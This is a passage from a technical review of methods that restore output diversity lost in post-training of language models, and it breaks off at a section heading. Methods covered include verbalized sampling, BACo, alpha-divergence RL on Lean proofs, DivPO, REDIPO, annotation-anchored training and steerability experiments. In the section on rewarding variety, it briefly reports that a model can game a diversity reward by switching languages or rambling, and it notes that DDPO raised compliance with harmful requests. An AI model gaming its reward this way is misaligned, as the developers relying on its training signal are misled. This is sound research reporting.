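Zhang and colleagues, who trace part of the narrowing to raters' preference for familiar text, change the request instead. Their reasoning is that the likeliest single joke about coffee is always the same joke, but the likeliest list of five jokes contains five different ones. Their method, verbalized sampling, also asks the model to state how likely each reply is:

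1. Ask for five replies, each with its text and a probability, sampled at random from everything the model might say. To get more unusual replies, ask only for ones with a probability below 10%.
2. Repeat the request until there are enough replies.
3. Use all of them, or draw one at random, either evenly or according to the stated probabilities.

The researchers compared this with asking for one reply at a time and with asking for a plain list. The first three rows of the table give average scores for difference in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row comes from 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, and gives the share of those answers that appeared in 100 replies.

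| Task | One reply at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Correct answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |

Asking for a plain list accounted for most of the improvement, between 59% and 89% of it in creative writing and about 95% on the factual questions. Both kinds of list lowered the share of correct factual replies from 100% to 96%.

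The probabilities made a larger difference when people rated the variety. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of stories at 2.74 for single replies, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. The results for poems were similar, at 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. For jokes, however, the plain list again produced nearly all the gain.

Zhang and colleagues also followed a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model through its training. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4. With ordinary requests, the score was 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO, but with verbalized sampling it was around 30 after both stages. DPO therefore seems to have narrowed how the model answers an ordinary request without removing its ability to write varied poems. Verbalized sampling recovered less of the diversity lost during supervised fine-tuning.

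Turning off Olmo 3's written reasoning restored variety mainly in summaries, and it made those summaries worse. Verbalized sampling worked better with larger models, whose gains in variety were 1.5 to 2 times those of smaller models. Smaller models also lost more quality when they had to produce a list.

The probabilities a model states can reveal answers it rarely gives. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, its average figures closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. This shows that the model still has a broad range of answers, but these probabilities are not equal, as "random" implies, because some states appear online far more often than others.

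*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports a similar contrast in simulated surveys. Simulated respondents who had to commit to particular options never chose 85 of the 206 available, but when the model gave probabilities instead, it assigned some to every option. In one set of questions, though, the probabilities were much less accurate than the committed answers, so including every option does not guarantee a realistic distribution.

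### Whether the probabilities are needed

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared verbalized sampling with asking a model to list every answer it can think of. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total. For example, if a model gives 50 answers and the 40 distinct ones average 3 out of 10 for quality, its coverage is 120 out of 500, or 24%. For questions with a short, known list of answers, coverage is the share of the list that the model finds.

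They tried two wordings, each with and without probabilities. One added "List all the possible answers you can think of" to the user's question. The other put the request in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message), as Zhang and colleagues did, but asked for all possible replies instead of five.

| Request | Llama 8B, known answers | GPT-4o, known answers | Llama 8B, open-ended | GPT-4o, open-ended |
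|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all, in the question | 88.6% | 89.8% | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| The same, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| List all, in the system prompt | 72.0% | 68.1% | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| The same, with probabilities | 79.2% | 68.6% | 25.5% | 17.5% |

The figures are based on 50 answers to each question with known answers and 200 to each open-ended question. Adding probabilities to the system prompt helped a little in all four comparisons. Adding them to the question reduced coverage in three of the four. The plain request in the question did best in three columns and was a close second in the fourth, so the wording and placement of the request mattered more than the probabilities.

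This doesn't directly contradict the earlier results, because Zhang and colleagues measured how different poems and stories were, while Liu and colleagues counted different answers and weighted them by quality. The newer study used only two models for this comparison, neither among the most capable. Still, anyone who wants many different answers should try a plain request for a list first.

### Lists and separate replies

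If the model produces the same list every time, even a varied list is little help to thousands of people who each want one story.

Both teams combined answers from several lists, but the diversity scores for creative writing can stay high even when the lists repeat one another. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 replies per prompt in six lists of five, which makes 435 pairs. If all six lists contained the same five jokes, only 75 of those pairs would be identical, and the average difference between pairs would be only 17% lower than if all 30 jokes were different.

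The coverage results are better evidence that the lists vary. In the open-ended test, Liu and colleagues increased the number of answers from 100 to 200, which took many separate lists. Llama 8B's coverage rose from 16.2% to 26.1% and GPT-4o's from 16.5% to 24.8%, so later lists were still adding new answers. But doubling the number of answers raised coverage by only 50% to 60%, so repetition was growing. *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* argues that methods designed for small sets of answers start repeating answers long before someone on a long search has learned enough to choose.

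Software can give users different replies by requesting a list behind the scenes and showing each user one item drawn at random. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in simulated conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. At each turn, the model proposed several replies and the software picked one. The simulated donations were closer to those of real participants than donations simulated with ordinary prompting. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on the human conversations. The drawback is that the model has to write extra replies that nobody sees.

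Lists also tend to contain weaker answers. When Liu and colleagues picked a model at random for each prompt and asked for one answer at a time, 50 requests produced an average of 13.7 different answers, with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Lists raised the number of different answers to 27.8 but lowered the average quality to 3.7. Quality declined over the course of each list, and on another set of prompts the listed answers were about a third as long as those requested one at a time. A list therefore suits titles or gift ideas better than complete stories.

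*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists several methods for making replies more varied, including String Seed of Thought, a prompting method that uses random strings as a source of variety.

### Using more than one model

If one model keeps leaving out a valid reply, another might give it. Liu and colleagues gave everyday requests to 18 open models and collected 50 answers per request from each. On about 30% of the requests, no model led the others by at least 5%, and on the rest the best model varied from request to request.

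They then trained a router, a small program that reads a prompt and predicts which model will give the best set of answers.

| How the model is chosen | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|
| At random for each prompt | 18.1% |
| The best model overall, for every prompt | 23.8% |
| By the router | 26.3% |
| The best model for each prompt, known in advance | 33.0% |

The router closed about a quarter of the gap between the best overall model and a perfect choice. Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, because the perfect choice was made after scoring the answers, so it benefits partly from luck. On a second set of prompts, the same router did not do significantly better than the best overall model, though another version did.

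OLMo 2 1B, one of the smallest models, scored highest overall. It averaged 42.6 different answers out of 50, but their quality averaged only 3 out of 10. GPT-5.4, which the researchers tested separately, gave 27 different answers of higher quality (4.7) and scored 21.1%. A model can therefore score well by giving many mediocre answers, which are useful for brainstorming but not for someone who wants a few good ones.

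A base model can also supply variety that its tuned version lacks. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B on open-ended requests. Out of ten replies, the base model gave an average of 8.1 different kinds and the tuned model gave 2.6. But the tuned model's replies scored 7.6 for quality, while the base model's scored 1.3.

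BACo switches between the base model and the tuned model while writing a single reply. In one version, the tuned model supplies function words, such as "and" or "if", to keep the text coherent. For other words, the base model supplies the next token whenever its most likely choice has a probability below a set threshold, because a low probability suggests that many continuations are possible.

Suppose a user asks for a summer destination and the reply so far is "You could visit". If the base model's most likely next word has a probability of 12%, below a threshold of 30%, the base model chooses the place. The tuned model might then supply the next word, "for", and much of the explanation that follows. A higher threshold lets the base model choose more of the words, which increases variety. On a combined measure of variety and quality, the best version of BACo improved on the strongest competing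 method by 21.3%, and human evaluations supported the result.

The base model made many of the choices in BACo, so BACo's success doesn't show that the tuned model could still have produced the missing replies itself. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the conversation dataset of the same name, points out that the narrowing comes partly from what the model has learned, not only from how software samples from it. It also argues that existing methods rarely let users get variety on demand. BACo's threshold does let users do this, but only if they can run both the base and tuned models. Many developers release only the tuned model, so their users are limited to prompts and the sampling settings the developer allows.

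## Can training keep both validity and coverage?

BACo and behind-the-scenes lists both require extra computation for every reply. Developers could avoid this if they could train a single model to give only valid replies and still cover most of them. Several training methods are meant to do this, but they differ widely in how much they reduce reliability.

### The base model with its invalid replies removed

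Suppose a checker could label every possible reply as valid or invalid. A developer could then draw replies from the base model and throw away the invalid ones. The rest would follow the distribution

p(y) = π_base(y) · v(y) / Z,

where v(y) is 1 for a valid reply and 0 for an invalid one, and Z is the base model's validity. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, propose making this filtered distribution the explicit target of training.

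Of all the distributions that never give an invalid reply, p is the closest to the base model. For any such distribution q,

KL(q ‖ π_base) = KL(q ‖ p) − ln Z.

The last term is the same for every q, and the first term on the right is zero only when q equals p. So any other fully valid distribution is further from the base model than it needs to be to exclude the invalid replies.

The table shows a base model with four possible replies to a request, and three ways of making it fully valid.

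| Reply | Base model | Filtered | Equal shares | Favourite only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (valid) | 30% | 60% | 33.3% | 100% |
| B (valid) | 15% | 30% | 33.3% | 0% |
| C (valid) | 5% | 10% | 33.3% | 0% |
| D (invalid) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Divergence from the base model | 0 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| Div | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.33 |

Filtering doubles the validity and leaves Div unchanged, because A, B and C keep their proportions of 6 to 3 to 1.

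Filtering also keeps the base model's imbalances. Reply C is still a sixth as likely as reply A after filtering. A base model's proportions reflect what people have written, so a filtered model asked for a random city would still name famous cities far more often than obscure ones. MARA targets equal shares instead, while stance-distribution matching and Spectrum Tuning take their target proportions from other data.

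### Choosing how to approximate the target

Filtering every request by trial and error would be slow, especially when valid replies are rare, so developers need to train a model to imitate the filtered distribution. Reinforcement learning with checked answers already has almost the same target, since its optimum approaches p as β falls towards zero. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore blame the loss of variety on how this training approximates the target. The training minimises the reverse KL divergence, which textbooks call mode-seeking.

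GX-Chen and colleagues objected that a sufficiently flexible model could match its target under either direction of KL. The direction still matters if a real model can only approximate its target. Kruszewski and colleagues think this limitation is part of the explanation, but they have not separated its effects from those of the course of training.

Their method uses a family of divergences with an adjustable number α between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α that measured typicality bias):

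D_α(π, p) = [1 − Σ π(y)^α · p(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)].

Near α = 0 this becomes the mass-covering forward KL divergence, and near α = 1 it becomes the reverse version. The researchers also prove that it splits into two parts. If V is the model's validity and π_V is its distribution over valid replies, rescaled to add up to one, then

D_α(π, p) = (1 − V^α) / [α(1 − α)] + V^α · D_α(π_V, p).

The first part depends only on validity. The second is zero when the model gives the valid replies in the target's proportions. As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit while the second stays bounded, so the total depends almost entirely on validity.

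Two imaginary models show the effect on the four-reply example. The broad model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 42%, 21%, 7% and 30%, so 70% of its replies are valid, and the valid ones are in the right proportions. The narrow model gives them probabilities of 93%, 1%, 1% and 5%. A lower divergence is better.

| α | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
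| 0.9 | 3.05 | 0.92 |

During training, the model writes four replies to each problem. A wrong reply gets a reward of 0, and a correct one gets (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α), up to a cap. In the narrow model, reply C has a probability of 1% against a target of 10%, while reply A has 93% against a target of 60%. At α = 0.25, the reward is 5.6 for C and 0.72 for A, so training pushes the model towards C. At α = 0.999, both rewards are almost exactly 1, the ordinary reward for a correct answer. Computing p(y) requires Z, which the method estimates from the same four replies.

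### Single attempts and many attempts at a proof

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Because Lean rejects faulty proofs automatically, one correct proof among hundreds of attempts is enough. They started from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model already fine-tuned to write proofs and trained it on about 10,000 problems. They then had each version attempt 200 new problems 256 times each.

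| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% |

Ordinary GRPO made single attempts much more reliable, but the starting model had overtaken it by 16 attempts. With 256 attempts, GRPO solved 11 fewer of the 200 problems than the starting model. No version was best at every number of attempts, since training with α = 0.997 gave the best single attempts and α = 0.25 solved the most problems overall.

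In the table, the model trained at α = 0.96 has nearly all of GRPO's gain and almost none of its loss, but luck on a few problems probably accounts for part of that result, since the versions trained at 0.95 and 0.97 scored 84.5% and 81.5% at 256 attempts. At the broad-coverage end, GRPO with a strong KL penalty did almost as well as α = 0.25, solving three fewer problems.

GRPO reduced the variety of the model's proofs. The researchers measured the entropy of the lemmas (previously proved results) that each model used on a problem. On average, the starting model used an effective 63 different lemmas per problem, the α = 0.25 model 48, and the GRPO model 13. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, the GRPO model produced the same proof 16 times.

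These results come from one model and one kind of task, and the team did not test instruction-following. *The Choice of Divergence* adds evidence from mathematics and database queries. Its method keeps rehearsing replies from the initial model, using forward KL or a related divergence. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k and prevented the model from losing skills outside the training tasks.

### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

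No program can check whether a short story is valid, so methods for open-ended requests start from human preferences or a reward model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, change the KL penalty used in preference tuning. The divergence is a difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = CE(π, π_ref) − H(π).

The cross-entropy, CE, is high when the model gives replies that the reference model would rarely give, and H is the entropy of the model's own replies. The single weight β normally controls both, so developers cannot ask for more variety without also tying the model more closely to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight, here called w. The optimum becomes

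π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/w) · exp(R(y)/w),

and setting w equal to β gives the usual result.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer one reply to another, the reference model gives both equally often, and β is 0.1. If ordinary training reached its optimum, the model would give the popular reply 99.9999% of the time. That share would be 99.9% with w at 0.2, 97% with w at 0.4, and 80% only with w at 1. A modest increase in w therefore does little to make the model give a reply that only 20% of raters prefer, though it has much more effect when raters like the two replies almost equally.

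The ratio w/β works like a temperature applied to whole replies, so it never changes their ranking by probability. Ordinary temperature flattens each token's distribution separately, which can make a garbled reply more likely than a good one.

The method weakens the reference model's influence. With β at 0.1 and w at 1, a garbled reply that the reference model gives a million times less often than a good one becomes only about four times less likely, before rewards are taken into account. This helps explain why quality fell at high settings and why the method worked best at intermediate ones. Slocum and colleagues also point out that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one of their datasets, often at random, so matching the raters' split exactly would reproduce their mistakes.

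Researchers trained Mistral 7B on human preferences with a new method and compared it with DPO at higher temperatures. They used three measures of variety and three of quality, and compared the methods on all nine pairs. The new method gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than ordinary temperature scaling in all nine, and than every sampling cutoff they tried in six. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model often named the doctor Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 produced more names but also strings of non-words, while the new method varied the stories with much less garbled text.

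Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, the new method solved 10% more than DPO when both had 128 attempts per problem, and it matched that DPO result with 84, although its single attempts were less accurate.

One of the quality measures was Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares replies to 500 difficult user requests. Scores on it fell as the replies became more varied. The evaluation did not include a test like IFEval, so it is unknown how this affected the models' ability to follow explicit instructions such as word limits.

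### Preferring rare replies that are good enough

Developers can also leave the training objective alone and change the pairs of replies that a model learns from. DPO usually learns from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies to a prompt. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, introduce a method called DivPO that selects pairs differently:

1. Draw several replies to the same prompt and score them with a reward model.
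2. Put the replies with scores near the top in one group and those near the bottom in another.
3. Choose the most unusual reply from the top group as the preferred one.
4. Choose the most common reply from the bottom group as the rejected one, then train with DPO.

The method can measure how unusual a reply is by its probability under the model, the frequency of its words, or another language model's assessment.

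In the main test, Lanchantin and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person 10,000 times, giving a first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON, a fixed data format. They measured variety as the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs. This ratio overstates variety for a model with few valid outputs, because values repeat more as a sample grows. The last column below therefore gives the approximate number of different values per attribute, calculated by multiplying the two percentages.

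| Model | Valid format | Variety among valid outputs | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1.2% | 120 |
| DPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,000 |
| DPO, with new replies during training | 99.99% | 8.5% | 850 |
| DivPO | 98.7% | 45.0% | 4,400 |
| DivPO, with new replies during training | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,400 |

Using the required format is a simple kind of instruction-following. The DivPO rows here are for the version that uses word frequency, which followed the format at a rate less than one percentage point below that of the matching version of DPO. The version based on the model's own probabilities lost up to two points. The counts support the reliability-first view in one respect. Ordinary DPO lowered the variety ratio, but it nearly doubled the number of different values because so many more outputs were valid.

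On general requests, DivPO's replies were 46.2% more varied than DPO's, and its win rate was 2.4% higher. Win rate measures how often a judge preferred a model's replies, not whether those replies obeyed every constraint.

### Bringing replies back from the base model

DivPO can only choose among replies that the tuned model still gives. If all 16 samples describe the same kind of monster, even the most unusual one is not very different. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, get around this with a method called REDIPO, which takes ideas from the base model:

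1. Draw 16 replies to each prompt from the base model and 16 from its tuned version.
2. Have the tuned model rewrite each base reply in its own style while keeping the subject.
3. Remove unsafe replies and those that a reward model scores well below the tuned model's average.
4. Measure how much each remaining reply differs in meaning from the one most similar to it.
5. Pair replies with similar reward scores, and mark the more distinctive one as preferred.
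6. Keep the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in distinctiveness, and train the tuned model on them with DPO.

Pairing replies of similar quality matters because DPO trains the model on whatever separates the preferred reply from the rejected one. If the preferred reply were usually also better written, the training signal would mix variety with quality.

The researchers used 5,535 prompts for brainstorming, creative writing and open questions. They measured constraint-following with IFEval and variety with NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten replies are meaningfully different.

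| Model | Different replies, before | Different replies, after | IFEval, before | IFEval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.56 | 6.00 | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.57 | 7.43 | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.16 | 7.42 | 74.3% | 68.4% |

The number of different replies rose by 134%, 33% and 44% in the three models. Just asking the tuned models for varied replies achieved much less. All three models also became slightly less likely to comply with harmful requests.

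REDIPO barely changed IFEval scores for Qwen and OLMo, but it lowered Llama's by six percentage points. Training for variety may not be the cause, because ordinary DPO lowered the same Llama model's score even further, to 64.5%, and DivPO lowered it to 60.4%. Further preference tuning of any kind seems to have hurt this model.

In Samuel and colleagues' comparison, DivPO did not increase variety in any of the three models, although Lanchantin and colleagues, who developed it, had reported large gains. Their largest gains came from narrow creative tasks, whereas Samuel and colleagues ran their own version of DivPO on a broad mix of prompts. The newer results show that DivPO does not always increase variety, but they don't refute the earlier ones.

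A comparison with DDPO, which gives more weight to training pairs with an unusual preferred reply, shows that greater variety can come with much weaker instruction following and safety. On Qwen3 4B, DDPO produced 6.8 different replies out of ten and REDIPO 5.9. But DDPO scored only 56.6% on IFEval, against REDIPO's 81.7%, and it complied with 29.6% of harmful requests, against 7.5%. The training data may explain much of the gap, because DDPO was trained on people's own stories and REDIPO on model-written replies to the same prompts.

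Replacing REDIPO's chosen pairs with random ones lowered OLMo's count the most, from 7.43 to 5.76, almost back to where it started. Removing the rewriting step lowered it to 6.64. Removing the quality filter or the matching of reward scores left the count above 7 but slightly lowered the quality and safety scores.

The rewriting does not always preserve the base model's idea. One of the researchers checked 30 rewritten replies per model and found that 93% of OLMo's, 87% of Llama's and 70% of Qwen's kept at least part of the original subject. Some of Qwen's new variety may therefore have come from the rewriting itself. NoveltyBench's count of different replies doesn't measure their quality, so some of the additional replies may not have been good.

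### Keeping the base model's choice of subject

Annotation-anchored training, the method proposed in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separates the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it. If z stands for a reply's subject matter, the probability of a reply is

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z), summed over every z.

R is how often the model chooses each subject, and Q is how it writes about that subject. Fine-tuning on a limited set of example replies normally changes both. The method lets fine-tuning improve Q while keeping R close to the base model's. This resembles filtering, except that it preserves the proportions of subjects rather than of individual replies.

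During pretraining, each passage comes with a short list of tags, such as its topic, location and the people it mentions, and the model learns to predict both the tags and the text. During supervised fine-tuning, the tags stand between the request and the reply, but the model receives almost no training on them. Fine-tuning therefore teaches it to write a good reply for given tags, but not which tags to choose. When a user makes a request, the model writes its own tags, hidden by the software, and then a reply that matches them. For one story, the tags included Baghdad and a character named Mir Hussein.

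The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters. They measured the variety of the models' stories by averaging the entropy of eight features, including setting, genre and narrative structure. At 2.5 billion parameters, the base model scored 8.56, ordinary fine-tuning 6.88 and the new method 8.30, so the new method avoided about 85% of the drop caused by ordinary fine-tuning. At 1 billion parameters, it avoided only 56%.

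A second experiment deliberately limited the fine-tuning data, about 200,000 short stories, to as few as five topics. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model's own stories just as narrow, but with annotations they stayed much more varied.

Test scores changed little. The largest model averaged 62.3% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 36.4%, compared with 35.4%. The researchers did not report whether it obeyed explicit constraints such as those in IFEval. They also stopped after supervised fine-tuning, and later training with DPO or reinforcement learning could still narrow the model's choice of tags.

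The main practical drawback is that developers must tag the pretraining data and train the model from scratch. When the researchers added annotations only during fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, closer to ordinary fine-tuning (6.64) than to the full method (7.67). REDIPO, by contrast, works on an existing model, and each training run took at most about five hours on one graphics processor.

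### Rewarding variety only above a quality threshold

Rewarding variety directly is risky because a model can earn the reward by switching languages, rambling or answering a different question. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes MODA, a reinforcement learning method meant to prevent this. A reply earns a reward for being different only if its quality exceeds a threshold, set for each prompt by comparison with a fixed reference model.

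MODA also adds a numbered token to each prompt. The numbers have no meaning at first, but during training the model learns to respond differently to each one. An application could then pick a number at random for each user, which would avoid the long lists and the second model that other approaches need.

MODA raised an embedding-based measure of variety by 29.1% and scores on five general tasks by 22.4% compared with the base model. Training on quality alone might have raised the general scores further, so this comparison doesn't show whether pursuing variety reduced the gain. The general scores also combine several abilities, so they don't isolate instruction-following.

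*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* presents DQO, a method that rewards a group of replies together for both quality and diversity. It measures diversity as the volume spanned by the replies' embeddings, much as EigenScore does. DQO increased variety in meaning on instruction-following, summarization, story-writing and reasoning tasks.

A quality threshold does not indicate whether the user wants variety. Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary GRPO and with DARLING, which rewards both quality and variety. DARLING generally kept more meaningful variety than GRPO, but every method in the comparison made answers less consistent when a question had only one correct answer. Samuel and colleagues similarly warn against using REDIPO for factual tasks.

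Even a task with many acceptable answers may not need special training for variety. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, used moral reasoning problems to compare methods that maximise reward with methods that aim for a spread of good answers. The reward-maximising methods produced answers that were just as good, but this doesn't settle how many moral views users should encounter.

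### Sameness that the measures miss

A training method can only be as good as its measure of variety. Ten stories might have different heroes, settings and plots, yet all open by describing the weather and move from grief to hope. They would probably score as varied on an embedding-based measure, even though someone who read all ten would notice the pattern.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested for this kind of sameness in stories' types of opening and emotional arcs (how the mood changes from beginning to end). Both became less varied, even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. A preliminary analysis suggests that training picked up and amplified hidden patterns in the preference data. For example, if raters slightly favour hopeful endings, a model rewarded for varied wording or subjects can still learn to make every ending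 hopeful.

This is the most serious objection to the gains reported for open-ended writing, since most of them are measured with embeddings or a language model's judgement of whether two replies differ. It doesn't show that the gains are false, because a model that invents ten kinds of monster is more useful than one that repeats the same monster ten times, even if all ten have sad histories.

Shypula and colleagues found that preference tuning reduced variety in sentence structure but preserved variety in meaning, so a measure of form alone would exaggerate the loss. Some measures also rate short replies as more varied, and a model trained to score well on them may learn to write less. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) controls for length when selecting training pairs and still reports more variety in creative tasks, with small losses or gains in quality. Samuel and colleagues checked that REDIPO's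 replies stayed about as long as before.

Annotation-anchored training could address emotional arcs, since developers choose the tags. The existing tags describe sentiment as well as topic and setting, so they may already protect some of the variety in mood, but the researchers did not include the emotional arc among the eight features they measured. A tag for how the mood changes over a story might protect variety in emotional arcs more reliably, but someone would have to notice the problem before developers knew to add the tag.

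The filtered target keeps all the valid replies in their original proportions, so it preserves the base model's mix of openings, moods and endings even if nobody has noticed or measured them. This requires labeling which replies are valid. A program can do that for Lean proofs. For stories, developers would need a reward model, and its bias toward hopeful endings could lead it to reject valid stories that end differently.

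## Does a narrow default make a model worse at obeying unusual instructions?

A narrow default matters more if the training that produces it also makes the model worse at following requests to depart from it. If users could always get something else by asking, the default would matter little. A model that suggests beef stew to everyone does no harm to a vegan if it switches to lentils when told about the diet. Developers could then keep the reliable default and skip costly training methods that preserve variety.

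In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) directly tested whether a narrow default makes a model worse at obeying unusual instructions. They distinguish two effects. In default collapse, replies to requests that name no perspective mostly express one perspective. In steerability loss, an instruction to take a particular perspective works less often or needs more forceful wording. A model with default collapse can still have steerable pluralism, the ability to adopt whatever perspective the user names, but a model with steerability loss cannot.

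A model can have a narrow default without being hard to steer, and vice versa. The stew model has a collapsed default but is perfectly steerable. The Llama 3.1 model that the researchers started from had a balanced default but steered badly on a small set of religious survey questions. Its default answers were split almost evenly between the majority positions of atheists and Protestants, but it followed instructions to answer as each group on only 42% of the questions.

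### Training models towards one side

The main experiment needed questions with two reasonable answers, so that a model's failure to give one of them would not be mistaken for good judgement. CDEval, a benchmark of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, offers two actions for each question, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The two actions represent opposite ends of one of psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural values. Other dimensions contrast deference to authority with equal standing, and individual choice with loyalty to a group.

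The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, which makes twelve runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. All the training questions were multiple choice. To see whether the effects spread to new topics, they kept every question about work and family out of training, along with a third of the rest.

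Each model answered the held-out questions repeatedly during training. One version of the prompt named no perspective. Another stated a principle, such as prioritising personal choice, and told the model to follow it even if the model would recommend otherwise. A question counts as steerable only if the model picks the requested action for both ends of the dimension, so a model choosing at random would pass about a quarter of the time.

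The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning.

| Stage | Picks the trained side by default | Follows instructions for both sides | Recognises the answers for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After training towards one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition tuning | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The starting default is necessarily 50% because the average includes runs trained towards either end. Steerability fell quickly, to 27% after 48 training updates, about a tenth of the first pass through the data. It ended at about 1% on work and family questions too. Guessing would give about 25%, so a rate this low means the models picked the trained side whichever side the prompt asked for.

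The loss was slower and smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judge model rated these replies from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the side in question. The default rating moved from 4.0 to 6.1 towards the trained side, although the training included no free-form answers. When the models were told to take the opposing side, agreement with that side fell from 6.3 to 5.9 after 48 updates and 4.9 after 1,314, and ended at 5.1. After 1,314 updates, their written replies to this instruction still favoured the opposing side on average, even though they almost never chose the opposing action when told to.

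The DPO runs give the clearest evidence that a narrow default need not make a model much less steerable. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every strength of the KL penalty (β), but its steerability varied widely. It still followed instructions for both sides on more than 80% of questions with β at 2, but on fewer than 25% with β at 0.05.

RLHF also narrowed the default and reduced steerability on multiple-choice questions, where steerability fell faster when the penalty was weaker. In free-form answers, how much steerability fell depended on the length of training, and models trained with the weakest penalties ended up somewhat more steerable than those trained with moderate ones. The multiple-choice figures are less dependable for RLHF because these models often gave most of their probability to tokens other than the two answer letters.

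Another experiment used preference data in which raters disagreed. With β at 0.001 and a 75 to 25 split in favor of the trained default, the model produced that default on 93% of questions, about as often as when raters were unanimous. With a 55 to 45 split, it produced the default on 70%.

### Unable to recognise a view, or unwilling to give it

Steering can fail because a model doesn't recognize which answer fits the requested view, or because it does and still gives its usual answer. To tell these cases apart, Dierking and colleagues showed each model a principle and two actions, and asked which action fits the principle better, regardless of the model's own preference. A model that answers correctly but won't choose that action when instructed to is failing in the second way.

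Most steering failures occurred on questions where recognition had also failed, so refusal accounts for only a small share of them. In Llama 3.1, recognition fell from 76% to 11%.

The models had not forgotten the opposing view, since they could still argue for it in prose, and they may still have been able to recognise it. Both 11% and 0.9% are below the rate for random choice. The models seem to have learned to pick the trained action whenever they saw such a pair, even when the question was about something else.

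The researchers then tried to repair the Llama models whose steerability had collapsed by fine-tuning them only on recognition questions, with the correct answers for both sides. After a few updates, recognition and steerability were both above 90%, and the models still picked the trained side by default on 90% of questions. Free-form steerability rose to 6.6, above its starting level of 6.3. This quick recovery suggests that the first round of training had mostly hidden the ability rather than destroyed it.

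The repair had side effects. The default stayed on the trained side for at least 92% of questions in ten of the twelve runs, but in one it fell to 35%. One run also gave usable free-form answers only 21% of the time. The recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts, so some of the gain may come from transfer between similar tasks.

A loss of recognition can't explain the decline in steerability on political questions from Pew Research Center surveys. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 towards the majority positions of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition tuning still raised steerability to 66%, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions.

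All these experiments used deliberately one-sided data, and each configuration ran only once. The one-sided training contained no instructions to take the opposing view, so it didn't train the models to follow them. Developers train deployed models on many goals at once, including following the user's instructions.

### Steerability in released models

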